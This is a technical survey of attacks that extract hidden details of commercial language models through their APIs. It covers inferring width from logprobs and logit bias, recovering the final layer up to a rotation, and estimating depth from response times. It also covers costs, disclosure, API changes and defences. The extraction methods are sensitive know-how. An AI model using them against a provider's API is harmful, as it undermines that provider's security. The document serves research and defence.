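They assumed that each reply came from one of $n$ fixed versions of the output, perhaps because OpenAI ran copies of the model on different hardware. To tell the versions apart, they left the two most likely tokens unbiased in every request. The gap between these tokens' logprobs doesn't depend on the biases of other tokens, for the same reason that $\log S$ cancels in the reference-token formula, so it can be used to identify the version. If one copy of the model gave a gap of 1.000 and another gave 1.003, the user could group the replies by gap and assemble a consistent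 output from either group.

The label takes up one more visible place, leaving three new logits per request instead of four. The user also has to collect enough replies from at least one version. With four versions, a full output takes about 133,000 requests on average instead of 25,000. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this raised the price of a complete image (the subspace that contains all of a model's outputs) from 512 to 2,724 US dollars.

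The approach works only if there are few versions and each stays the same. If the server added fresh noise to every reply, each reply would have its own label and could not be grouped with others.

### Lower costs once the image is known

A user who has the image can reconstruct later outputs from far fewer measurements. The four-token model in the previous section produced the logits (2, 1, 3, 1) for one prompt and (1, 3, 4, −2) for another, and those two lists are enough to describe its image. Suppose the user measures only the first two logits for a new prompt and finds 3 and −1. The only linear combination of the earlier lists that starts with 3 and −1 is twice the first minus the second, so the other two logits must be $2 \times 3 - 4 = 2$ and $2 \times 1 - (-2) = 4$.

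In a real model, about $d$ measurements determine the values for the rest of the vocabulary in the same way. Each new output then takes on the order of $d$ queries instead of $v$, where $v$ is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues estimate about 800 queries per output, down from at least 20,000. This reduction also applies when the API returns only the winning token.

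The user must first collect $d$ full outputs at the higher price, so the method is worthwhile only for someone who wants many more outputs than that, for example to train an imitation of the model. But one person could publish the image for everyone else to use until the provider changed the output matrix.

### What the 2024 measurements found

Carlini and colleagues measured the widths of five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024. They chose these models because OpenAI had given permission in advance.

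| Model | Width | Queries for the width | Cost of the width | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

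OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. It asked the team not to publish the two gpt-3.5-turbo widths, but agreed that the team could publish the other three because it had already deprecated those models.

The claims about the final layer have less evidence. The paper states at one point that extracting the layer worked for all five models, but its results table marks the extraction as not implemented for babbage-002 and the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, to keep their weights secure. The team compared recovered weights with the real ones only for ada and babbage. The paper also describes the attack as applicable to GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, but reports no measurements of either.

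Carlini and colleagues also tested which kind of normalisation ada and babbage used. The rank fell by one when they subtracted the average output, as it should for a model with LayerNorm. This fits what was publicly known, since GPT-3 reused nearly all of GPT-2's architecture. They couldn't repeat the test on gpt-3.5-turbo because they had already deleted the data.

In February 2024, Finlayson and colleagues measured the width of a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo (0125). They collected nearly 6,000 outputs with the method for inconsistent APIs, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They nevertheless guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would have raised the estimate.

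The second reason is sound, but the first is weak. The width OpenAI confirmed for babbage-002, 1,536, is not a power of two, and neither are two of the four widths in the first LLaMA family, 5,120 and 6,656. Developers do tend to use multiples of 128, but 4,608, which is in the measured range, is also a multiple of 128. A model with that width would have produced the same measurement without any corrupted outputs. Finlayson and colleagues report no confirmation from OpenAI. Carlini and colleagues measured different versions of the model, so even the figures they withheld might not settle the question. Nobody has publicly checked the measured range, and 4,096 is a guess based on it. Finlayson and colleagues' suggestion that the model had about 7 billion active parameters depends on that guess.

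### Disclosure and the changes to the APIs

In a blog post, Carlini and colleagues say they had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They built a working version in November. In December they notified every provider they knew to be vulnerable, and several others that might be vulnerable to variants, and gave them the standard 90 days to fix the problem. Google changed its API first, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the team published soon afterwards.

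They argued that withholding the method would have achieved little, since Finlayson and colleagues had found the same weakness independently. The two teams disagreed about whether it needed fixing. Finlayson and colleagues called it a feature and saw no need for providers to change their APIs. They pointed out that knowing the width doesn't let a competitor copy a model, while customers can use the image to check which model they are paying for.

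After OpenAI's change, logit bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer altered the returned logprobs, as a user worked out in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on the company's developer forum. An unlikely token therefore stays out of the top-k list however large its bias, so the API doesn't return the logprob that the reference-token formula needs. A participant in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dated the change to about 4 March and noticed that the API now returned up to 20 logprobs instead of five.

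The change also affected people who weren't trying to infer the model's width. The user in the first thread had been giving certain tokens a bias of 100 so that the list would show only their logprobs, and asked for another way to get them. A longer list helps only when the tokens of interest are already among the 20 most likely.

According to Carlini and colleagues, the change significantly raises the cost of the attack but doesn't prevent it, because the search on winning tokens still works. In their view, Google adopted the same basic strategy as OpenAI. Anthropic had never offered logit bias and was not vulnerable.

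Providers have since restricted these options further, though not necessarily for this reason. Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models lists logprobs, top-k logprobs and logit bias as unsupported. A reply to J_Kvt's question on Google's forum states that Gemini 3 models lack logprobs by design. On the same forum, a reply to *We need a logit_bias parameter* promises to pass the request to the product team, which suggests that the Gemini API doesn't have the option. Without logprobs or logit bias, none of the methods described so far can work, and outsiders have to use cruder signals such as response time.

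### Defences and what they cost

A provider can stop these methods by removing logit bias, but developers use it to keep answers in a required format, block unwanted words and imitate the effects of further training. A milder defense is to reject requests that use both logit bias and logprobs. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this makes their attack about ten times as expensive, and it doesn't affect users who need only one of the two options.

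They also suggest replacing logit bias with a block-list, a list of tokens that the model may not produce. They say this would preserve one of the main uses of logit bias and prevent the attack. But based on their own mathematics, the block-list seems safe only if the API hides logprobs or computes them before it applies the block. Blocking a token redistributes its entire probability to the other tokens, much as lowering its logit by 1 redistributes part of it. If the API then recalculated the top token's logprob, the increase would reveal the blocked token's probability.

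Rate limits would affect ordinary customers less, but they are awkward to run. The provider would cap the number of biased requests per prompt so that an attacker collects fewer logits than the model's width. It couldn't base this cap on the true width, because the cap would then reveal it. Since one person can open many accounts, the provider would also have to record prompts across all accounts, which Carlini and colleagues warn is a privacy risk. It could instead look for suspicious patterns of requests, but attackers have often evaded earlier systems that did this.

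Adding noise to the logits makes the results less precise for everyone. Carlini and colleagues simulated noise that stayed the same whenever a user repeated a prompt, so the user couldn't average it away. The error in the recovered layer grew with the noise, but they didn't report how much worse the model's answers became. Storing weights at lower precision, which providers already do to save memory, gives no protection. When the team stored LLaMA 7B's weights with 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16, they recovered the same width from the same number of queries.

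Changing the model itself could remove the weakness. Carlini and colleagues propose splitting the final layer in two, with a nonlinear step between the halves and an intermediate vector longer than the vocabulary. The logits would no longer lie in a small subspace. For a vocabulary of 100,000, though, the second half alone would have more than 10 billion weights, more than the whole of LLaMA 7B. Finlayson and colleagues consider architectures without the bottleneck, such as models that read and write single bytes, but call this the most expensive of the defences they discuss because the provider would have to train a new model.

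The cheapest defence for users is to make the model look wider than it is, as Carlini and colleagues did with GPT-2 Small. With $U$ for the added columns, which lie at right angles to the existing ones, and $g$ for the random numbers that multiply them, the logits become

$$z = Wh + Ug.$$

The outputs now vary in as many directions as $W$ and $U$ have columns combined. The provider must make the new columns small enough that the noise doesn't change the model's answers, but large enough that the false dimensions are hard to distinguish from the real ones.

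The random numbers would also have to stay the same whenever a user repeated a prompt. Otherwise the user could average many replies, and the false dimensions would shrink while the real ones remained. With this precaution, an outsider who measured a width of 1,024 could conclude only that the true width was at most 1,024. To rule out the disguise, the outsider would need information from the provider, such as OpenAI's confirmation for its five models.

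## Recovering the final layer, and why recovery stops there

The outputs that reveal a model's width also reveal most of its output matrix $W$. Carlini and colleagues recovered this matrix for ada and babbage, up to an unknown change of coordinates. A more demanding method can reduce the ambiguity to a rotation, but no set of outputs can determine that rotation. The layers below $W$ are much harder to recover.

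### The output matrix times an unknown matrix

The four-token model from the earlier sections produced the logits (2, 1, 3, 1) for one prompt and (1, 3, 4, −2) for another. Side by side, these lists form a matrix that factors as

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

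The first matrix on the right is $W$, and the second contains the two hidden states. So a user who has collected two outputs has $W$ multiplied by an unknown square matrix, which Carlini and colleagues call $G$.

In a real model, any $d$ independent outputs would do the same, but a singular value decomposition is more precise because it can combine many more than $d$. It writes the matrix of outputs as $Q = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ contains the singular values and the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular directions. The user keeps only the $d$ large singular values. Since $Q = WH$, where $H$ contains the hidden states, multiplying by $V$ gives

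$$U\Sigma = QV = W(HV) = WG, \qquad G = HV.$$

The user can calculate $U\Sigma$ from the outputs but can't calculate $G$, which depends on the hidden states.

The columns of $WG$ span the same subspace as the columns of $W$. As Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in 2024, the "final layer" in this sense is the same thing as the model image. It doesn't show how the model represents individual tokens. In $W$, the rows of the first two tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1), at right angles to each other. In the recovered matrix they are (2, 1) and (1, 3), which are only 45 degrees apart. (Colour-matching experiments leave a similar ambiguity about the receptors in the human eye.)

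At a width of 4,096, $G$ has $4096^2$, or about 16.8 million, unknown entries. The output matrix of LLaMA 7B has 131 million entries, so the outputs leave about one unknown for every eight weights. A user who has logprobs instead of logits faces another 4,096 unknowns, because adding a constant to every entry in a column of $W$ shifts all the logits equally and doesn't change the probabilities.

### How closely the recovered weights match

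To measure the errors, Carlini and colleagues found the square matrix that brought each recovered matrix closest to the real one. They then calculated the root-mean-square (RMS) difference between the aligned and real weights.

| Model | RMS error |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.00005 |
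| ada | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 0.0007 |

For comparison, the paper gives a difference of 0.02 between the real weights and those of a randomly initialised model. The errors for Pythia and LLaMA are at least 250 times smaller than that. Those for GPT-2, ada and babbage are only about 30 to 50 times smaller, although the paper describes the improvement as a factor of 100 to 500.

The alignment does not explain the good match. For LLaMA 7B, it has only 4,096 adjustable numbers to match the 32,000 weights in each column, so a random matrix aligned the same way would still leave about 93% of the original error. The alignment requires the real weights, so an outsider couldn't calculate the error alone, and the team needed OpenAI's help to check ada and babbage.

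### The rotation that outputs cannot reveal

Suppose a provider rotated every hidden state in the four-token model by 90 degrees, so that (2, 1) became (−1, 2). If it rotated the rows of $W$ the same way, they would become (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying the new rows by the new hidden state gives 2, 1, 3 and 1, the same logits as before.

The provider could do this to a whole transformer. Each layer reads from a running list of $d$ numbers and adds its result to that list. Carlini and colleagues prove that one can rotate the weights that write to the list and reverse the rotation in the weights that read from it, which gives a model with different weights and identical outputs for every possible prompt. $W$ is therefore not identifiable, meaning that no number of queries could determine it uniquely. Khilar (2026) writes in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that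 no statistic a user could calculate from the logits would distinguish one rotation from another.

Without normalisation, the same argument would apply to any invertible matrix, including one that stretched the list in some directions. But the normalisation steps divide the list by a measure of its length. A rotation preserves that length, while a stretch generally changes it and so alters the result. The unavoidable ambiguity is therefore a rotation (or a reflection), which has $d(d-1)/2$ free numbers, or about 8.4 million at a width of 4,096. In a model with LayerNorm, the rotation must also preserve the direction in which all entries are equal, but this removes only 4,095 of those free numbers.

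Outside knowledge about the weights might make it possible to remove the rotation. Providers often quantise large models, rounding each weight to one of the few values that 4 or 8 bits can represent. Almost any rotation would move the weights off these permitted values, so Carlini and colleagues suggest searching for a matrix $WG$ whose entries are all permitted. Reordering its columns would give other such matrices, but they would differ only in the order of the hidden state's entries.

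The search is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, though particular cases may be easier. The idea also depends on the provider having quantised $W$ itself, but Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that providers generally leave the output matrix at higher precision.

### From a sphere to an ellipsoid

Normalisation also lets the user narrow $G$ down to a rotation. RMSNorm scales each list to length $\sqrt d$, which places every list on a sphere. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned scale, which can be treated as part of $W$. A linear map turns a sphere into an ellipsoid, so the logits lie on the surface of an ellipsoid within the model image.

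Two dimensions are enough to show what the ellipsoid reveals. The hidden states (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1.4, 0.2) all lie on a circle of radius $\sqrt 2$. In the four-token model, the first logit $x$ is the first entry of the hidden state, and the third logit $y$ is the sum of both entries. A user who saw only these two logits would get the points (1, 2), (1, 0) and (1.4, 1.6). An ellipse centred on the origin satisfies $ax^2 + bxy + cy^2 = 1$, so each point gives one linear equation in three unknowns. The solution is

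$$x^2 - xy + \tfrac12 y^2 = 1.$$

The matrix of this equation, its inverse, and the inverse divided by the squared radius of 2 are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal of the last matrix contains the squared lengths of the two token rows, and the off-diagonal entry is their dot product. The rows therefore have lengths 1 and $\sqrt2$ and are 45 degrees apart, which is correct for (1, 0) and (1, 1). The user knows the rows' lengths and the angle between them, but not the directions in which they point.

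If the normalisation step includes a bias, the ellipsoid's centre is also unknown. There are then $d(d+3)/2$ unknowns, or 8,394,752 at a width of 4,096, and each output supplies one equation. Finding the width takes only slightly more than 4,096 outputs.

### Fitting the ellipsoid

Carlini and colleagues described this method and tried it on Pythia-14M, but considered it too expensive for large models. Finlayson and colleagues studied it more closely in 2025, mainly because an ellipsoid that is hard to reconstruct can be used to check which model produced an output.

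Their procedure begins with $d$ full outputs, which give the model image. They need only about $d$ logits from each further output, and they fit an ellipsoid to these shorter lists. From the fitted ellipsoid, they recover how much the final layer stretches the sphere in each direction, the orientation of the stretched sphere, and the bias. They can't recover how the model rotated the sphere before stretching it, because rotating a sphere leaves it unchanged.

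The ellipsoid is harder to fit because the points don't lie exactly on it. Models add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator when normalising, to avoid division by zero. This shrinks the numbers in each normalised list slightly and moves its logits slightly inside the ellipsoid. The method of Carlini and colleagues accepts any surface with a quadratic equation, and on small models the best fit was sometimes not an ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that considers only ellipsoids.

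They tested the method on a language model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64. The estimated bias, stretches and rotation were all close to the true values, though $\varepsilon$ made the estimated stretches consistently a little too small. Using more outputs improved the estimates until this error dominated. On a randomly initialised model without $\varepsilon$, the errors were below $10^{-15}$. The error from $\varepsilon$ should matter less in large models, where normalised lists are closer to the correct length.

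Noise in the logits is a bigger problem for recovering the matrix than for measuring the width. Khilar added noise to the outputs of a toy model of width 64 and still found the correct width when the noise was as large as a typical logit. But the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, from 0.000003 to 0.036 over the range tested.

### The cost at full scale

The number of outputs grows with $d^2$, and each output requires about $d$ logits. If an API returns only a few logprobs per request, the attack therefore takes on the order of $d^3$ requests. Prompts also have to get longer as $d$ grows, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens provides only 100,000 different one-token prompts. Their length grows with $\log d$, so the total number of prompt tokens is of order $d^3 \log d$.

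Finlayson and colleagues estimated the price from OpenAI's rates on 16 September 2025.

| Model | Assumed width | Outputs needed | Price of the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

Carlini and colleagues had estimated that recovering $WG$ for babbage-002 would cost $12. The new figures may also be too low, because they assume that logit bias still changes the logprobs OpenAI returns, as it did before March 2024.

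The user must then fit the ellipsoid, which takes time of order $d^6$, so doubling the width $d$ multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues timed their program on widths from 8 to 256, using 64 processors. They extrapolated that fitting the ellipsoid for a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years, but warned that the figure was only meant to give an intuition.

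The estimate reflects the program and the hardware more than the inherent difficulty of the problem. At a width of 8,192, the fit involves about 33.6 million equations in as many unknowns. Solving them once takes roughly $4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or about half a day at $10^{18}$ operations per second, the speed of the largest supercomputers. Memory would be a greater obstacle, since the coefficients alone would fill about 9 petabytes. Finlayson and colleagues found that memory limits already ruled out graphics processors for sufficiently large models, and that faster approximations ruined the accuracy. The money and memory required make the method impractical for a large model for now. They leave open whether a better algorithm exists, and nobody has proved that the method must remain impractical.

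### A small part of the model

Even a perfect copy of $W$ would be a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 7B, $W$ has $32{,}000 \times 4{,}096$ (about 131 million) weights, about 2% of the total. In LLaMA 65B, it is twice as large but only 0.4% of the total. The share falls because $W$ grows in proportion to the model's width, while each layer grows with the square of the width. Larger vocabularies partly offset this. In Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, $W$ accounts for roughly 6.5% of the weights.

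The final layer matters much more if the rest of the model is already public. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2021) on models that combine a public pretrained network with a private final layer. If the other layers are also secret, a user can't use $W$ to turn a prompt into an answer because they can't compute the hidden state.

### How small networks give up all their weights

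Researchers can recover every layer of some small networks, except for details that don't affect the output, such as how the neurons are numbered. The best-known methods apply to networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The network's output therefore has a kink wherever one of these results crosses zero.

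Take a network with two inputs and the output

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 4) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + 1).$$

When $x_2$ is kept at 0 and $x_1$ increases from 0, the output stays at −1 until $x_1$ reaches 2, then starts to rise. The gradient, which lists the slope in each input direction, is (0, −1) just before this kink and (6, 2) just after it. The second neuron contributes the same amount on both sides, so the difference of (6, 3) comes from the first neuron and equals three times its weights, (2, 1). The position of the kink then gives the constant, −4, because $2 \times 2 + 0 - 4 = 0$. The user can't separate the factor of 3 from the weights but doesn't need to, since tripling a neuron's output has the same effect as tripling its weights and constant.

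Carlini and colleagues trace this approach to Milli and colleagues (2019), who recovered two-layer ReLU networks almost bit for bit from their gradients. Jagielski and colleagues (2020) showed that a user could estimate those gradients by comparing the outputs for pairs of nearby inputs. In the example, increasing $x_1$ from 2.1 to 2.101 raises the output from −0.4 to −0.394, which implies a slope of 6.

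Rolnick and Kording (2020) and Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) extended the approach to deeper networks. In these networks, the kinks form boundaries between regions where the output is linear. These boundaries can in principle reveal the architecture as well as the weights (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026, *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*). The attacks start at the input and recover one layer at a time.

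Language model APIs don't meet several of the conditions this requires. Customers send tokens, so they can replace "ferry" with "train" but can't increase one entry of the model's input by 0.001. Many transformers use smooth activation functions, which have no kinks. The methods for ReLU networks also can't handle transformers' attention and normalisation steps, or the connections that carry each list past a layer. The models are orders of magnitude larger than any network researchers have recovered exactly. APIs also return numbers with limited precision, and estimating a slope means dividing one tiny change by another, which magnifies rounding errors.

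### Extracting single transformer components

In 2026, researchers overcame some of these obstacles, but only for isolated components that accept any list of numbers as input. Hasan and Vassilev studied the feed-forward block, the part of a layer that transforms the list at each position. They used curvature, or how the slope changes as the input moves, instead of kinks. Each neuron adds curvature in a pattern that depends on the direction of its weights, and each output of the block mixes the same patterns in different proportions. The user can separate the patterns and recover the directions by comparing several mixtures.

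They tested this on small image-recognition transformers. Using 8,193 queries to a block that takes 64 numbers as input, they recovered weight directions whose average cosine similarity to the true ones was 0.92 for one common activation function and 0.94 for another (1 would be a perfect match). They then kept these directions fixed and trained the other weights of a replacement block. With this block in place, the full model agreed with the original on more than 92% of images.

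The number of queries is $2d^2 + 1$, or about 34 million at a width of 4,096. A commercial language model's API doesn't allow any of them, because each requires the user to send chosen numbers directly into a block and read the block's raw output. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that users could have this access where different machines run different parts of a model. They also assume that the user knows the block's size and activation function.

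*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies the other main component through a single attention head, which sets how much weight each position in the text receives. The model takes a sequence of vectors and returns one number, a weighted average of the values $x \cdot v$, where $x$ is an input vector and $v$ is a learned vector. A square matrix determines the weights by scoring each input vector against the last vector in the sequence.

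If the sequence has only one vector, its weight is 1 and the output is $x \cdot v$, so the user can find $v$ with $d$ queries. Once $v$ is known, the user can compute the two weights in a two-vector sequence from the output. The logarithm of their ratio equals the difference between the two vectors' scores, which gives one linear equation in the entries of the matrix. Another $d^2$ queries provide enough equations to recover the matrix exactly, unless $v$ is zero.

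Transformers normally have many heads in each layer, and Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that the heads' weights are not always identifiable. If two heads score positions identically, the output depends only on the sum of their value vectors, so no one can tell from the output how that sum is divided between them. Two heads in a trained model are unlikely to match this way. The proof therefore rules out a guarantee of recovery for every possible model, but leaves open whether a user could recover the heads of a typical one.

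### Working down from the final layer

A user who knows $W$ up to a rotation could instead work backwards from the outputs, converting each into its hidden state, up to the same rotation. But the hidden state is the normalised form of a vector to which every layer has added. If that vector is (2, 1), the last layer may have added (0.5, −1) to (1.5, 2), or (1, 1) to (1, 0). The user can't tell which from the final vector alone, and normalisation has also removed its magnitude.

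Khilar examined what the hidden states reveal about the layer beneath, using a toy model with a width of 64. The inputs to that layer varied in only 8 directions, but its nonlinear step mapped them onto a curved surface that spanned 40 dimensions. The rank method therefore gave a width of 40, while measuring small neighbourhoods on the surface gave 7 or 8 dimensions. The gap showed that the layer was nonlinear but didn't reveal its weights.

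1,792 of the 2,048 weights in the layer's first matrix could change without affecting any output, because they acted only in directions that the inputs never used. Khilar also added two neurons that cancelled each other out, so the number of neurons in the layer couldn't be determined from the outputs. He concludes that a better algorithm would not make it possible to recover deeper layers, because the outputs don't uniquely identify their parameters.

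This conclusion goes further than the toy model can support. A large share of its weights are free because it was designed to use only 8 of 64 input directions. Real models seem to use far more of their width. In GPT-2 Small, for example, the final hidden states varied noticeably in 757 of 768 directions. Spare neurons don't prevent someone from copying what a network does, and researchers have extracted ReLU networks despite similar ambiguities. Khilar leaves a proof for realistic architectures as an open problem.

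Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond one layer, because the model is nonlinear. The methods for single components can handle some of that nonlinearity, but the attacker must control the numbers entering a layer and see the numbers leaving it. An API allows neither for the layers inside the model.

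## Estimating width and depth from single logprobs and response times

Each layer of a model takes time to run, so a user who can't see inside the model may still be able to estimate how many layers it has. In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues published NightVision, a method that estimates width from sampled tokens and depth from response times. It assumes an API that returns only one logprob for each generated token and doesn't accept logit bias. The reconstruction methods of 2024 wouldn't work under these restrictions.

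### Collecting a common set of tokens

Without logit bias, the user can't choose which token's logprob to see, and can only send a prompt many times and record the logprob of each token the model samples. The rank method requires logprobs for the same tokens under every prompt, but different prompts make different tokens likely.

The four-token model of width 2 shows the problem. Its second prompt gives the fourth token a probability of 0.0017, and its third prompt gives the second token 0.0045. A user who drew 100 tokens from each prompt could easily miss both. The common set, meaning the tokens seen under all three prompts, would then contain only the first and third tokens. Subtracting the average from each prompt's pair of logprobs would give (−0.5, 0.5), (−1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5). These are multiples of one another, so the width would appear to be 1. In general, a common set of $m$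 tokens can reveal at most $m - 1$ dimensions, so it must contain more than $d$ tokens to reveal all $d$, however many prompts the user sends.

Ellis and colleagues used 20,000 prompts and sampled up to 1 million tokens from each. They looked for prompts that leave the model unsure what comes next, such as short strings of random characters, and raised the temperature to 2. For one such prompt, the 100 most likely tokens accounted for 68% of the probability at the normal temperature and 14% at temperature 2. For a more predictable prompt, the top 100 accounted for 34% at temperature 2.

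Even perfectly flat probabilities would require a lot of sampling. If all $v$ tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely, $N$ draws from each of $D$ prompts would give a common set with an expected size of

$$v\left(1 - (1 - 1/v)^N\right)^D.$$

The bracket is the chance that a given token appears at least once under one prompt, and raising it to the power $D$ gives the chance that the token appears under all of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a vocabulary of 128,256, 1 million draws from each of 20,000 prompts would give only about 35 common tokens, while 1.2 million draws would give about 23,000. Discarding prompts also enlarges the common set. With 5,000 prompts, 1 million draws would give about 16,000 common tokens. Ellis and colleagues therefore repeatedly remove the prompt or token with the largest share of missing entries until the table has no gaps.

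### Finding the width without a clear gap

When users could recover nearly every logit, the singular values dropped sharply at the width. In NightVision's sampled data, they decline smoothly instead. Ellis and colleagues square the singular values to get eigenvalues, then apply the arctangent, which compresses the large values into a plateau and leaves the small ones nearly unchanged. Their program finds a range that should contain the end of the plateau, then takes the position of the sharpest downward bend in that range as the width.

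For OLMo-3 7B, an open model from AI2, the range was 3,585 to 4,730, and the estimate was within a few places of the true width, 4,096. Llama 3.1 8B has the same width, but its range was 1,655 to 3,077, so the estimate was too low. The paper attributes this to too few samples, which fits the calculation above.

The program then rounds the estimate up to the next multiple of 128, because developers favour such widths and insufficient sampling makes estimates too low. An estimate of 4,020 would correctly become 4,096. But rounding adds at most 127, so it can't correct an estimate that is much too low. For example, 3,077 would become only 3,200.

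The test covered 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. The average error in width was 23%, and the largest errors, on models from the Llama, Granite and Qwen families, were 49% to 64%. Ellis and colleagues had tuned the program on seven other models from the SmolLM, Qwen and Granite families, and 25 of the 32 test models came from these same families. The method could therefore be less accurate on a company's model from a family it wasn't tuned on.

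For mixture-of-experts models, the average error was only 9%. Ellis and colleagues suggest that these models are easier to estimate because each token passes through only a few experts. A simpler explanation is that the ones they tested all had widths of 2,048 or less, and narrower models require fewer common tokens.

### From response time to depth

A model first processes the whole prompt (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). If the prompt is long and the answer is a single token, prefill takes up nearly all of the response time.

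In a standard transformer, attention compares each position in the prompt with every earlier position. The number of pairs grows with the square of the prompt's length, $\ell$. The cost of each comparison grows with the width, and every layer repeats the process. Ellis and colleagues therefore model response time as

$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha,$$

where $\beta$ depends on the hardware and software and $\alpha$ covers fixed delays. They fit both constants by linear regression on models of known depth and width. They then insert the estimated width of the target model and solve for $L$.

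Suppose Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, takes 1.5 seconds to answer a prompt of 20,000 tokens and 5.1 seconds for 40,000. (These times are invented.) Between the two prompts, $\ell^2$ rises by 1.2 billion and the time by 3.6 seconds, so the slope is 3 seconds per billion. Extending the line back to $\ell = 0$ gives an $\alpha$ of 0.3 seconds. An unknown model on the same server takes 1.22 and 3.98 seconds, a slope of 2.3, and its estimated width is 3,584. The slope equals $\beta L d$, so

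$$\hat L = 32 \times \frac{2.3}{3.0} \times \frac{4096}{3584} \approx 28.$$

Timing determines only the product of depth and width. If the width estimate were 25% too low, the depth estimate would be a third too high. An API that returns only text doesn't provide the logprobs needed to estimate width, so the user could estimate only the product.

The prompts also have to be long, because with short prompts most of the time goes to the work in each layer other than attention, which grows with $\ell d^2$. Ellis and colleagues give a formula for the prompt length at which attention starts to take more time than this other work, which is about 16,000 tokens for Llama 3 8B. Two of the Granite models accept only 4,096 tokens, and the errors in their estimated depths were especially large.

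### From depth to parameter count

To get from width and depth to a parameter count, Ellis and colleagues use the formula for LLaMA-style models from the section on width. With the ratios of Llama 3 8B, their default, it becomes

$$P \approx 2vd + 13Ld^2.$$

The example uses the depth and width of Qwen2.5-7B, which has a vocabulary of 152,064. For this model, the first term is 1.09 billion and the second is 4.68 billion, for a total of 5.77 billion.

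The model has 7.62 billion parameters, so the estimate is 24% too low. The width and depth are exactly right, but Qwen's feed-forward blocks are larger than the default, which causes the error. Using the model's own ratios gives the correct total. Ellis and colleagues used a model's own ratios when they had them on record, but nobody outside the company would have them for a secret model.

The formula has no term for the number of experts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30.5 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.2 billion when it uses the correct width and depth and the default ratios, about a tenth of the true total. The paper includes mixture-of-experts models in some of its averages, but lists their deployment among the conditions where the timing estimates are untested.

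### How accurate the estimates are

Ellis and colleagues report an average error of up to 53% in depth and parameter count for models above 3 billion parameters. For smaller models, the errors often exceeded 100%. In a separate plot of error against the number of tokens used, the average errors at the largest token count are about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count.

The averages differ partly because the figure omits the smallest models. These tend to be narrower, so their widths are easier to estimate, and leaving them out raises the average width error from 23% to 40%. The depths and parameter counts in the figure are also calculated from estimated widths, so errors in width affect both. The 53% may be based on known widths, but the paper is inconsistent about this: one caption mentions a known width, while the text describes using the estimate. Despite the added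 error from estimated widths, the depth error is lower in the figure, probably because of the choice of models, which the paper describes in three slightly different ways.

For the 19 test models with more than 3 billion parameters, guessing 32 layers every time would have estimated depth better than the timing method did, with an average error of about 17%. Those models have between 16 and 48 layers, and most have between 28 and 40. The timing method might work on a model with 120 layers, where the guess would be useless. But the test included no such model, so it can't show that timing adds anything to what people already know about typical designs.

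### The price of the width estimate

Ellis and colleagues conclude that current APIs aren't restricted enough to hide a model's architecture, but the number of tokens their method needs weakens that claim. Estimating the width takes $10^{11}$ to $10^{12}$ tokens per model, with a median of about $4 \times 10^{11}$. That is 12 to 190 times as many as the logit-bias method of Carlini and colleagues needs.

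The comparison favors NightVision because its token count is the number needed to get within 30% of the true width, for the 23 configurations that got that close. The older method usually found the width almost exactly.

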